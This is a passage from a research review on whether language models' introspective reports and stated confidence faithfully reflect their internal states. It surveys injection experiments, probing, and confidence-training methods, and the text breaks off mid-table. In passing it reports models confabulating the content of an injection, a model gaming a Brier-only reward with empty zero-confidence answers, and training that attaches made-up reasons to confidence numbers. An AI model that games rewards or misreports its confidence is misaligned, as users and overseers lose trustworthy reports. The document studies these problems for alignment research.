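*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts in two open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4 to 54 percent of its coherent replies, but it named the right concept in at most 14 percent. Neither model falsely reported an injection in the control trials, though Qwen had only 30 of these and Llama 50.

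"Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both models, making up 75 percent of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21 percent of Llama's. Qwen's other wrong guesses also tended to be more concrete and pleasant than the injected concepts. If the models had been detecting the content of the injection, one would expect their wrong guesses to resemble it.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an anomaly and then make up its content, producing the right word only when steering pushes the text towards it. The timing of Qwen's guesses fits this account, since wrong ones came about 12 words into the reply and right ones after 15 to 43 words. When the researchers stopped steering at the end of the prompt, Qwen noticed injections about as often but mentioned the right concept much less, at least for injections in the middle and later layers.

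They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who may really sense that something has happened and then explain it with a plausible story. Stated confidence could work the same way. A model might have a real internal basis for going below its usual 90, but make up the choice of 60 rather than 40.

The detection itself is also partly in doubt. At many layers, Qwen answered "yes" as often when asked whether *another* model had received an injection as when asked about itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore rely on layers where the question about itself produced clearly more "yes" answers. But at one of those layers, under strong steering, Qwen also answered "yes" 29 percent of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands.

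In Lindsey's design, the model's state is unusual on exactly the trials where someone altered its activations, so it could answer correctly by detecting either the alteration or only that something was unusual. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) uses a different control, adding trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often mistook these for trials with altered activations, even when told to distinguish the two.

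Singh and colleagues take this as a sign of general anomaly detection, not self-monitoring. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change is introspective access if the report depends internally on that change and doesn't merely translate it into words. This reply is somewhat convincing for stated confidence, since a person who feels unsure can report the feeling correctly without knowing its cause. A user needs to know whether the model registers its doubt, and the source of the doubt matters less.

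### How a model detects an injection

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces how Gemma 3 27B detects an injected concept. By default, features in the later layers, called "gates", make the model answer "no". An injection activates other features in the layers just after it, called "evidence carriers", which suppress the gates. Different concepts activate different carriers, but the carriers act on a common set of gates. Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's distinction between noticing and naming.

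This circuit does more than link certain concepts to the word "yes". In 23 percent of pairs drawn from the easily detected concepts, adding the difference between the two concepts triggered detection, and so did adding its opposite. That could not happen if a single direction controlled the answer.

Zou and colleagues found a similar division among attention heads. A group in the middle layers affects whether the model reports a change, and one or two heads in a later layer help select the position. Those later heads attend mainly to the token just after the altered one. Gemma likewise keeps a usable evaluation of an answer at the post-answer position, so models may commonly store information about a piece of text on the token that follows it.

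Training determines much of what a model reports. Before chat training, Gemma reported an injection about 40 percent of the time, whether or not there was one. Copies of OLMo 3.1 32B are available from each stage of training. The first that could tell trials with an injection from trials without one came after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. Before the removal, Gemma had evidently registered many injections internally but answered that there were none.

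### Has anyone injected confidence itself?

No published experiment seems to have added a confidence direction to a model's activations and then asked the model whether anything had altered its confidence. The closest experiment, in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), edited text instead of activations. It cut off worked solutions just after a mistaken step, inserted confidence tags of 95, 50 or 10 percent, and had four models continue. The models responded to the tags, but their own stated confidence rarely indicated a mistake. They could read the tags in the text, so responding to them required no self-access.

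Ferrara instead looked at confidence after making other changes to models. He altered the activations of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. Pooled over more than 11,000 pairs of trials, their answers had an AUROC of 0.5007, which is no better than guessing. The information was present in the models, since linear probes detected the change with 75 and 96 percent accuracy in the two for which he had calibrated the strength of the interventions.

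One of the eight, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same yes-or-no answer every time but was less confident in it after a real intervention. Its confidence separated real interventions from sham ones with an AUROC of 0.647. A stated confidence can therefore contain information about a model's internal state that its answer lacks. But Qwen may not have detected the intervention itself, because injections may make models less certain in general, as the critique of 14 models suggests. Testing this would require checking whether its confidence also falls on unrelated questions.

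The argument that a model detects an injected concept relies on that concept being irrelevant to the question. This is true of bread but not of confidence, which is relevant to every question, including "Did you detect an injection?" A model pushed towards doubt might stop giving its usual "no" because it has become less sure of everything. Results from Gemma hint at an overlap between detection and confidence. Macar and colleagues compared the concepts Gemma detected easily with those it tended to miss, and found that the direction separating them promotes words such as "facts" and "knowledge" and suppresses "confused" and "ambiguous". They suggest that this direction captures something like confidence.

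### Could an outsider predict it as well?

Even a report with no bypass may contain only information that an outsider also has. Nisbett and Wilson compared people with outside observers. The corresponding question for models is whether they have privileged access, meaning information about themselves that someone with the same text does not have.

Information that seems available only to the model can sometimes be predicted from its input. Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which models had to predict how strongly they would hold to a known fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, when the prompt claimed it was Rome. The correct labels came from the models' activations. But a simple classifier matched or beat the models using only the representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", before the model's layers had processed them. On one kind of label, the classifier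 was right 57 percent of the time for Gemma 3 27B, while the model was right 48 percent of the time.

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers to MMLU questions were right. If models had self-knowledge, each should have predicted its own results better than the other model did. When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen predicted both models' results better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater factual knowledge, since it answers 83.5 percent of the questions correctly and Llama 78.3 percent.

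To remove that advantage, they hid the answers and had the models predict from the question alone. Neither model did noticeably better at predicting itself. In their highlighted example, Llama correctly predicted whether its own answer would be right 77.6 percent of the time, and Qwen did so for Llama's answers 78.2 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because always predicting that Llama would be right should score about 78 percent, and two predictors that barely improve on that base rate will score about the same. But Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern when the answers were visible, without training, and in other model families.

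They then trained Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models at once. It predicted the correctness of Llama 3.1 8B with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.86 when they trained it on Llama's record alone. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 0.87 and 0.81. Other models' records evidently help predict whether a given model will be correct, so much of what makes an answer likely to be right is common to all of them. Xiao and colleagues call reliable confidence estimation a skill that models learn from such records, not one that relies on introspection. The trained predictor also far outperformed Llama 3 70B's own confidence, but that comparison doesn't test self-knowledge, because only the predictor had learned from thousands of graded answers.

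### Questions on which models disagree

The overlap between models can also hide self-knowledge. If two models usually succeed on the same questions, information that predicts how one will do also predicts how the other will do. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of mathematics problems. They therefore looked separately at the questions that only one model got right.

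Researchers trained probes to predict whether each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters would answer a question correctly. The probes used activations from the end of the question, before any answer. Some read the model's own activations, and others read those of another model processing the same question. Across all questions, reading a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. On questions where the models differed, it gave an advantage for factual questions but not for mathematics.

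The difference between subjects makes sense because whether a model has memorised who won an obscure award depends on its particular training, while the difficulty of a calculation is largely visible in the problem. The advantage on factual questions was also absent in the earliest layers and grew with depth, as one would expect if it reflected how well the model had retrieved a memory.

The advantage is small, however. It was 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over layers, in a version of the analysis that also used a larger Qwen model. The reported figures imply that the probes reading a model's own activations scored about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions, which is close to chance.

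Selecting questions that exactly one of the two models answers correctly also puts the probe on the other model's activations at a disadvantage. A probe on Llama's activations partly picks up whether Llama will succeed, which normally helps to predict Gemma's success. On these questions, however, Llama succeeds only when Gemma fails. Some of the gap may therefore arise because this information misleads the Llama probe, rather than because Gemma's activations contain more information about Gemma's success. Even so, the probe can be misled in this way only if activations contain information about a particular model's own success, so some model-specific knowledge probably exists. This doesn't show that a model uses that knowledge when it states its confidence.

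### Reading the confidence off the reasoning

An outside observer has more evidence when a model reasons in writing. Podolak and Verma gave DeepSeek's reasoning to a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, which listed the answers considered in the reasoning and predicted which one DeepSeek would give. They used the spread of these predictions as a measure of doubt. With about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, this measure identified DeepSeek's wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's own stated confidence.

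The scores don't establish Podolak and Verma's conclusion that almost the entire confidence signal is accessible in the reasoning. The rank correlation between the reader's doubt and DeepSeek's confidence was only 0.57, so the two often ranked the same answers quite differently, even though they predicted errors about equally well. To find out whether DeepSeek's confidence contained anything extra, the researchers would have had to check whether it still predicted errors after controlling for the reader's estimate. The results do show that a user with the reasoning and a second model could have flagged errors about as well without asking DeepSeek how sure it was.

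### A guessable report can still have an internal cause

An outsider's success at predicting whether a model's answers are correct doesn't show what produced the model's stated confidence. A colleague who knows that someone skipped breakfast could guess that she is hungry by noon, but her hunger still causes her to say so. Swapping activations between questions changed Gemma's rating while the text stayed the same, which shows that the rating depended on those activations, even if another model could have predicted it. Interventions like this test what a report depends on, while comparisons with outsiders measure how much it adds to what others could work out.

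Even if a model predicts its own behaviour better than outsiders can, it may not be introspecting. Singh and colleagues point out that everything a model does uses its internal states, including judging whether a film review is positive, which nobody calls introspection. They want evidence that a model also represents those states as its own. They cite an experiment by Binder and colleagues (2024) in which a trained model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the same information. The first model may have done this by working through the situation as it normally would and reporting the result. A model asked for its confidence could likewise answer the question again and base its report on how easily the answer comes. This would give it an advantage over outsiders without access to how sure it had been the first time.

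A model's report of a clearly internal state can also be accurate without depending on that state. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B to report the activation of a single neuron at a given token. On new text, its reports closely matched the true values. But when the researchers overwrote the neuron's value, the reports often did not change to match, and for neurons in late layers they were usually no better than chance. The model had learned to estimate the value from other signals that normally accompany it. Tang and colleagues call this causal bypass too, though here the intervention leaves the report unchanged instead of altering it directly. A model that learns from ordinary examples to state its confidence could likewise be accurate on familiar questions, but give the same report when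 the signal it is supposed to report changes.

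## Does training a model to report confidence make the reports more faithful?

Most of the models in these experiments learned to state their confidence as a by-product of general training. Developers can also train models to do this directly, which usually makes the reported confidence much more accurate, but not necessarily more faithful. For example, a model that used to report a confidence of 90 for every answer might learn to report 40 for answers about obscure awards, which improves its calibration but gives no information about any particular answer.

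### How ordinary training inflates confidence

A chatbot starts as a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Developers fine-tune it on example conversations and then usually train it on preferences between replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to score replies roughly as people would, and the chatbot learns to write replies that score highly.

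In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared two models before and after preference training. On commonsense questions, the models' stated confidence varied widely on a scale from 0 to 10 before training and clustered near the top afterwards. To find out why, the researchers gave reward models two copies of the same reply, one with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently rated the more confident copy higher, even when the reply was bad. The copies differed only in their confidence scores, so training with such a reward model encourages a chatbot to state high confidence whatever its internal state.

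Leng and colleagues then trained a reward model to favour high confidence scores on preferred replies and low ones on rejected replies. On school mathematics problems, this lowered the calibration error of Llama 3 8B by 6.4 points compared with ordinary RLHF. But the method uses preference as a stand-in for correctness, and people sometimes prefer a wrong reply.

Rewarding only correct answers also encourages overconfidence, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports training the base model Qwen2.5-7B this way on questions that require facts from several paragraphs. The model's accuracy rose from 39.7 to 63.0 percent, but it put nearly all its confidences between 90 and 100 percent, and their AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.50, which is chance. Damani and colleagues say that such training hurts calibration,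 and on six other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, the expected calibration error (ECE) did rise, from 0.40 to 0.46. On the training task it fell from 0.53 to 0.37, because accuracy had moved closer to the model's high confidence.

Besides harming stated confidence, post-training makes token probabilities less well calibrated, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues note. The training method matters as well as the data. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning gave Qwen3-4B well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and preference optimisation on the same data made calibration worse.

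Models can still express low confidence after this training. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, strongly steering the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B with a direction from the base version lowered its average confidence from 88 to 11 percent.

### Choosing a target

Training a model to report confidence requires a target for how likely each answer is to be correct, but researchers can't observe that probability for a single answer. In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans used GPT-3's accuracy on each type of arithmetic question as the target. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, set a separate target for each question. They sampled several answers, measured how often the most common one appeared, and converted that share into the accuracy typical of answers with that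 level of agreement. After fine-tuning, GPT-4.1-mini's ECE on school mathematics fell from 0.75 to 0.04 and its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76, with little change in accuracy.

These targets reflect what the model tends to answer, so they are more specific than an average for a type of question. But each example pairs a question with only its most common answer, so a model could learn the targets by recognising which questions it answers consistently, without evaluating the answer.

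Zhang, Liu and Patras (2025), in *GrACE*, read confidence from the model's final activations instead of having it write a number. They add a special confidence token to the vocabulary and train the model to end its answers with it. The confidence is the probability the model gives that token:

confidence = exp(e · z) / Σ_v exp(e_v · z)

Here z is the last layer's activations at the confidence token, e is the vector that represents this token, and the sum covers every token v in the vocabulary. A linear probe is used to sort answers into groups, and the target for each answer is the share of correct answers in its group. On trivia questions, the method gave Llama 3.1 8B an ECE of 0.059 and an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.115 and 0.70 for confidence stated in words.

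Reading confidence directly from a model's activations doesn't guarantee that the report is faithful. The probability of every token comes from the final activations in the same way, including the "90" from a model that wasn't trained to report confidence. The formula doesn't show whether those activations reflect an evaluation of the answer or reflect the type of question.

### What a scoring rule rewards

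Researchers can avoid choosing a target by rewarding the stated number according to whether the answer turns out to be right. One option is the Brier loss, the squared gap between confidence and outcome. For an answer with probability p of being right and a stated confidence of q, the expected loss is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term (q − p)² is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the best report is the true probability. The other term, p(1 − p), doesn't depend on q. It is large when p is near one half and small when the available information nearly settles whether the answer is right.

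The two invented reporters from the calibration example both had an ECE of zero but had different Brier losses. One based its confidence only on whether a question was easy or hard. The other also used an internal signal that split the hard answers into two groups, one right 70 percent of the time and the other 10 percent.

Question only: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.165

With the signal: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.12

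Training on this loss therefore rewards a model for using the signal. But if the hard questions came from two topics, and the model got 70 percent right on one and 10 percent on the other, a reporter that recognised the topic would also score 0.12. **A scoring rule rewards useful information equally whether it comes from the model's own state or from clues in the question.** If the clues are easier to learn, the model may well learn them first.

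Damani and colleagues combined this loss with a reward for being right:

reward = correct − (q − correct)², where correct is 1 or 0

When q = p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², so the model does best by giving its most probable answer and reporting the probability truthfully. The reward for being right is essential, because a model trained on the Brier loss alone learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated but always wrong. With the combined reward, Qwen2.5-7B reached 62.1 percent accuracy on the training task, with an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69.

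In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) use a logarithmic rule that gives a reward of log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. Even if the rule added 1 for a right answer, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn more, using natural logarithms, than an honest answer whose chance of being right is below about 65 percent. Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoid this problem by generating the answer first and training only the confidence. On trivia questions, Llama 3 8B's ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and its AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86.

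The researchers conclude that training lets the model express information it already holds internally. The trained model also outperformed a linear probe on its activations (AUROC 0.82), so its reports probably use information the probe missed. This comparison can't show whether that information is about the particular answer or the question's difficulty.

### Better numbers from the same information

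Some of the improvement may come from rescaling the reported numbers. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) examined a model that predicts future events. The model's stated confidence separated right from wrong forecasts as well as a probe did (AUROC 0.758 and 0.756), but its ECE was higher, at 0.093 compared with 0.044. Forecasts with a stated confidence of 93 percent were right 70 percent of the time. Training the model to report 70 percent in those cases would improve its calibration without adding any information about individual forecasts.

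Training can even improve calibration while removing information from the reports. Wang and colleagues tracked three reinforcement learning methods during training and found that the Brier loss and ECE improved, but AUROC fell. The models tried few different confidence values per question, so training had little to select from. Supervised fine-tuning beforehand doubled the number of values they tried, and AUROC then improved as well.

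### Training on paired right and wrong answers

The training method in *ADVICE* removes the shortcut through question difficulty. Seo and colleagues kept trivia questions that a model answered correctly when it always took the most probable next token. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. This produced between 1,000 and 2,000 training examples, depending on the model. One loss preserves the model's ability to answer questions, and three others apply to its confidence:

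difference loss = max(0, 0.6 − JSD(P_right, P_wrong))

margin loss = max(0, 1 − (μ_right − μ_wrong))

sum loss = |1 − (μ_right + μ_wrong)|

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the confidence distributions after the two answers, and its maximum here is about 0.69. The μ terms are the average confidences, from 0 to 1. The difference loss pushes the distributions apart, the margin loss pushes the right answer's confidence above the wrong answer's, and the sum loss pushes the two averages to add up to 1. A reporter that used only the question would give both answers the same confidence, leaving the difference loss at 0.6 and the margin loss at 1.

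Seo and colleagues trained the models only on trivia but also tested them on MMLU and on LogiQA, a set of logic problems. The table shows results for two of the three models before and after training.

| Questions | Gemma 2 9B, ECE | Gemma 2 9B, AUROC | Llama 3.1 8B, ECE | Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.22 → 0.06 | 0.53 → 0.77 | 0.17 → 0.10 | 0.56 → 0.77 |
| MMLU | 0.21 → 0.06 | 0.50 → 0.66 | 0.27 → 0.09 | 0.51 → 0.69 |
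| LogiQA | 0.39 → 0.12 | 0.51 → 0.58 | 0.54 → 0.23 | 0.51 → 0.58 |

Accuracy changed little. Calibration also improved in formats the models had not seen in training, such as percentages. On LogiQA, however, the trained models' reported confidence still did not distinguish well between right and wrong answers, even though calibration error fell by more than half.

When Seo and colleagues trained Llama without the margin loss, adding the sum loss reduced its calibration error on MMLU from 20.5 to 5.5 points. The sum loss constrains average confidence but doesn't require the right answer to get more confidence than the wrong one. So part of the improvement on unfamiliar questions probably comes from lower confidence overall.

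Training can also produce good discrimination without pairing answers. ConfTuner, which trains the final number on a version of the Brier loss, reached a higher AUROC than ADVICE for Gemma on all three datasets, including 0.71 on LogiQA.

### Does the improvement come from the answer?

Seo and colleagues tested this by replacing the answer with padding tokens. Before training, the models stayed highly confident even though there was no answer to rate. After training, their confidence shifted towards the lowest values. Attention from the confidence to the answer also increased after training. In one example, the answer "Exile" was not among the ten most influential tokens before training but ranked third afterwards.

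The padding test is good evidence that the trained models respond to whether there is an answer. It doesn't show how well they distinguish "Canberra" from "Sydney", since they could have learned to give low confidence to any input without a proper answer. The gains in AUROC suggest that the models also learned something about real answers, but some of those gains could have come from recognising hard questions. Seo and colleagues say that stronger dependence on the answer caused the better calibration, but their tests show only that the two changed together.

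Few studies have probed or steered a model, or swapped its answers, both before and after confidence training. This padding test is one of them. A related check is to add up a model's confidence in rival answers to the same question, which should total at most 100 percent. A model that reported 40 percent for every answer would reach 120 percent with three answers. For the model that Damani and colleagues trained with the Brier term, the totals were close to 100 percent on the training task. They were often higher on other datasets, though less so than for the model trained only for correctness. But a model can also lower these totals by reducing every number, without its reports depending more on the answers.

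### The answer's text and the process behind it

Even if a model's confidence depends on its answer, it may not depend on how the model reached that answer. ADVICE trains a model asked for Australia's capital to report high confidence when its answer is "Canberra" and low confidence when its answer is "Sydney". The model could do this by checking the answer against what it knows about capitals, as it might check somebody else's answer. The resulting rating would not measure how sure the model was when it chose the answer.

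The model could also learn from the training pairs to give high confidence to its own first choice, because that is the right answer in every pair. The wrong answer is one it gave when sampling allowed less probable words. This would make the report more faithful in one sense, because it would reflect how strongly the model favours the answer. But the model would also give high confidence to a mistake it makes every time, and no training pair corrects this, because Seo and colleagues dropped every question on which the model's first choice was wrong.

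These possibilities are hard to separate in a model that answers without written reasoning. Such a model recomputes its activations from the text, so its confidence could depend on the activations that led to its choice while appearing to depend only on the text. Replacing the answer with padding removes both the text and everything the model would compute from it, so the test can't be used to determine whether the confidence had depended on the text or on those activations.

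### Training on the model's own activations

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, tried to base a model's stated confidence on its internal activations. They trained a probe on the activations of the reasoning model Qwen3-14B just before its final answer, then had the model answer each question 20 times. They replaced the confidence in each response with the probe's estimate and trained a model on the edited responses. On trivia, the ECE fell from 0.178 for the original model's stated confidence to 0.024 for the trained model's. Across three other sets of factual questions, it fell from 0.542 to 0.113.

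Training on measured accuracy worked less well, with an error of 0.227 on the three other datasets, even though measured accuracy was closer than the probe's estimates to the model's true success rate. Xi and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to report the probe's estimates because the information behind them is in its activations. Measured accuracy also includes variation that the activations don't reflect, which the model can only memorise question by question. This result is some of the best evidence that a trained report can draw on an internal signal. But a probe may also respond to features of the question, such as its topic, which a model could easily learn too.

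Xi and colleagues took the probe's estimates from the reasoning version of Qwen but trained the base version on them, because this improved accuracy. The trained model therefore learned numbers that described the activations of another, closely related model, which complicates the idea that it is reporting on itself.

The probe was also much better at identifying which questions the model could answer than which of the model's answers to a question was right. Its AUROC for different answers to the same question was only 0.65. The researchers trained the best-calibrated version on the average of the probe's estimates for each question, so every response to a question got the same number. This reduced the error on unfamiliar datasets further, to 0.099. The averages still reflected what this particular model knew, but they didn't depend on which answer it had given, whereas the training in ADVICE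 requires different numbers for different answers.

Neither the probe nor the trained model could detect consistent mistakes. In a multiple-choice version, some questions got the same wrong answer whatever order the options were in. For these questions, average confidence was between 0.65 and 0.89 in every method tested, and the probe's estimate averaged 0.67.

### Does the written doubt affect the number?

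Damani and colleagues trained a model to answer, analyse what might be wrong and then state its confidence as a number. They tested how much the analysis matters by telling the model to skip it, and by adding it to a model trained only for correctness.

| Training | Analysis | ECE, training task | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness and Brier loss | Yes | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Correctness and Brier loss | No | 0.09 | 0.26 |
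| Correctness only | Yes | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Correctness only | No | 0.37 | 0.46 |

The analysis improves calibration, but most of the gain on the training task remains when the model skips it. Skipping it puts the model in a format it did not train on, which could account for part of the difference. When the researchers kept the solution and answer fixed and sampled 16 analyses, the final confidence usually varied little. Either the model raised the same doubts each time, or it had largely settled on a confidence level before writing the analysis.

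Damani and colleagues also trained separate classifiers to predict from a model's output whether its answer was right. The analysis helped classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but one with 7 billion did about as well without it. So the analysis contains useful information, but a capable classifier can get similar information from the solution. This doesn't show whether the model itself uses the analysis when it states its confidence. To test that, an experimenter would have to change the doubts in the analysis and see whether the stated confidence changes.

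The way researchers make training examples can teach a model to confabulate. Damani and colleagues found that their model's analyses were generic on mathematics problems, so they had another model, DeepSeek-R1, write 500 better ones. They told DeepSeek-R1 to write in the first person, "as if you wrote the solution". Training on these examples before reinforcement learning raised the AUROC on mathematics from 0.67 to 0.78, but it also taught the model to describe doubts about its own work in another model's words.

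Xi and colleagues changed the confidence numbers inside the model's reasoning as well as the final one. In one response, the model said its confidence was around 85 percent "because I've heard this before". They changed the number to 66 percent and kept the reason. A filter removed responses whose tone didn't fit the new number. In the trained model, the number in the reasoning differed from the final one by more than 20 points in only 0.1 percent of the responses that stated both, compared with 28 percent for ConfTuner, which trains only the final number. Training on the edited responses makes the model more consistent, but it also teaches the model to attach plausible reasons to numbers that came from elsewhere.

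### Transfer to unfamiliar tasks

If training taught a model to read a general internal signal of doubt, its reports should also improve on new kinds of questions. The table compares models before and after training, using datasets that were not part of that training. For Xi and colleagues, it uses the version with one number per question.

| Training method | Unfamiliar questions | ECE | AUROC |
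|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Average of six datasets | 0.40 → 0.21 | 0.54 → 0.68 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues | Commonsense | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.54 → 0.64 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues | Medical exams | 0.45 → 0.11 | 0.51 → 0.66 |
| Xi and colleagues | Average of three factual datasets | 0.54 → 0.10 | 0.72 → 0.79 |

The gains in AUROC are more informative than the gains in calibration, because a model could improve its calibration on hard questions just by reporting lower confidence. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that calibration transferred from mathematics to obscure factual questions, and calls it a "meta-skill" that doesn't depend on factual knowledge. The model answered very few of those questions correctly, so its better calibration proves little. But it also did well on a measure of how its confidence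 ranked the answers, which suggests that it had learned more than to lower its confidence.

Other results are evidence against a single general signal. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that methods based on hidden activations gave no stable improvement when transferred between factual recall, logical reasoning and mathematics. When Xi and colleagues applied their trivia probe to mathematics, it still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were no longer accurate.

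A separate model can also learn confidence estimates that transfer, so good transfer doesn't require self-access. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trained a companion model to estimate another model's confidence and applied it to versions of that model from other stages of training. The companion's AUROC stayed between 0.87 and 0.89. In experiments by Damani and colleagues, when the model had not trained on DeepSeek's analyses, separate classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.78 on mathematics, compared with 0.67 for the model's own stated confidence. On unfamiliar datasets, the model did better than the classifiers. They suggest that sharing representations between answering and rating may help the model, but they also mention its written analysis and the changing conditions of reinforcement learning as possible explanations.

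Steyvers and colleagues tested whether training a model on one way of expressing confidence improved its performance on another. In one task, the model answered a question and gave a number for its confidence. In the other, it saw two questions and chose the one it was more likely to answer correctly. If both tasks used the same internal estimate and training improved that estimate, training on one task should have helped with the other. Training on either task alone did not reliably improve the other, while training on both together brought broader gains. The two tasks might still share a signal if training on one changes only how the model turns that signal into a number or a choice. A model that has learned to give accurate numbers has therefore not necessarily become better at judging what it knows.

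## How could the tests be combined on a model trained to report confidence?

Calibration can't show whether confidence training taught a model to use an internal signal or just to recognise hard questions. Answer swaps and activation swaps are more informative, but the results of each could still have another explanation. A laboratory could rule out several of these explanations by running both kinds of swap on the same questions, before and after training. Researchers have used each part of this experiment, but apparently never all of them together on one model trained to report confidence.

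### Three versions of one model

The laboratory needs the original model, the same model after confidence training, and a twin. The twin starts as a copy of the original and gets the same training, except that it learns to predict whether another model's answers are right. If confidence training mainly teaches a model to check answers, the twin should learn much the same skill.

How the model was trained affects whether an answer swap is useful. *CALIBER* (2026) sorts training methods by whether the model gives its confidence before or after reasoning, and by whether the target is the correctness of one answer or the success rate over many attempts at the question. For an answer swap, the model must give its confidence after its answer. The training target should be the correctness of that answer, because training on the success rate for the whole question doesn't reward the model for taking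 into account which answer it gave.

The usual test for privileged access compares two different models trained on the same data about one of them. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Models trained on the other model's behaviour did as well as models trained on their own. But two models may also differ in what they know. Xiao and colleagues, for example, found that Qwen predicted both models' results better than Llama did. A twin, by contrast, starts with the same knowledge as the trained model.

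The twin learns which subjects the other model is bad at, while the trained model learns its own weak subjects. That difference alone could make the trained model better at predicting itself, so the main comparisons should hold the question fixed.

The twin might also learn to report on itself by accident. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to explain its behaviour, varying the share of training labels that agreed with its current behaviour. When at least 70 percent agreed, the explanations matched the model's current behaviour better than its original behaviour. At 60 percent or less, they matched neither well. Ashuach and colleagues found that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of factual questions, so labels about the other model would be true of the twin about 80 percent of the time. That is above the 70 percent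 threshold, though the threshold may not apply to confidence.

The laboratory can reduce this overlap when it chooses the training questions. If the models agree on 80 percent of 10,000 questions, it could train both versions on the 2,000 on which they differ and 2,000 on which they agree. Keeping only the disagreements would be a mistake, because the other model would then be right exactly when the original was wrong, and the twin could succeed by inverting a judgement about itself.

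### Changing the text and the state separately

The text manipulation replaces "Canberra" with a plausible wrong answer, "Sydney". The experimenters record the stated confidence once with the activations the model computes from the new text, and once after restoring the activations it had just after "Canberra". They need both measurements because, if confidence stays at 80 with the original activations restored, the model may have relied on those activations or it may have ignored the answer altogether.

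The state manipulation keeps the answer "Canberra" but replaces the activations at the post-answer position with those from another question, once from a low-confidence question and once from a high-confidence one. Repeating both swaps after "Sydney" covers the remaining combinations of text and state and shows whether their effects are additive.

Experimenters should always take the activations from the version they are testing, because confidence training may change the model's internal state as well as its report. Tang and colleagues trained small sets of added weights to report a neuron's value. When they switched these weights off for the text the neuron's value came from and left them on for the request, the reports followed interventions no better than chance. The best layer to patch may also change during training, so experimenters should choose it for each version by the same rule,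 using questions separate from those in the test.

### What each account predicts

In the table, "readout" means the model reports how sure it was when it chose its answer, and a record of that confidence reaches the post-answer position. "Later evaluation" means the model judges the finished answer and stores the result there. A dagger marks predictions that two accounts share.

| Comparison | Readout | Later evaluation | Learned story |
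|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer for the original, activations recomputed | No change † | Fall | No change † |
| Wrong answer for the original, original activations restored | No change † | Smaller fall | No change † |
| Low-confidence donor for a high-confidence one, from different questions of the same type | Fall † | Fall † | No change |
| Donor after a wrong answer for a donor after the right answer to the same question | No change † | Fall | No change † |

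The three accounts predict different columns, although no single row separates all three. Two variants complicate this. In one, the model evaluates the answer only on request, so restoring the original activations should not change how much a wrong answer lowers confidence, and donors should have no effect.

In the other variant, stated confidence is a readout of how strongly the model favours the answer now in its turn. This variant predicts that stated confidence will fall for "Sydney", as later evaluation does. A correct answer in unusual words can distinguish the two explanations, because unusual wording greatly lowers token confidence but shouldn't much affect a judgement of whether the answer is right.

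### A worked example

Suppose the trained model gives these average confidences. All the numbers are invented.

| Answer shown | Activations after the answer | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Its own | 80 |
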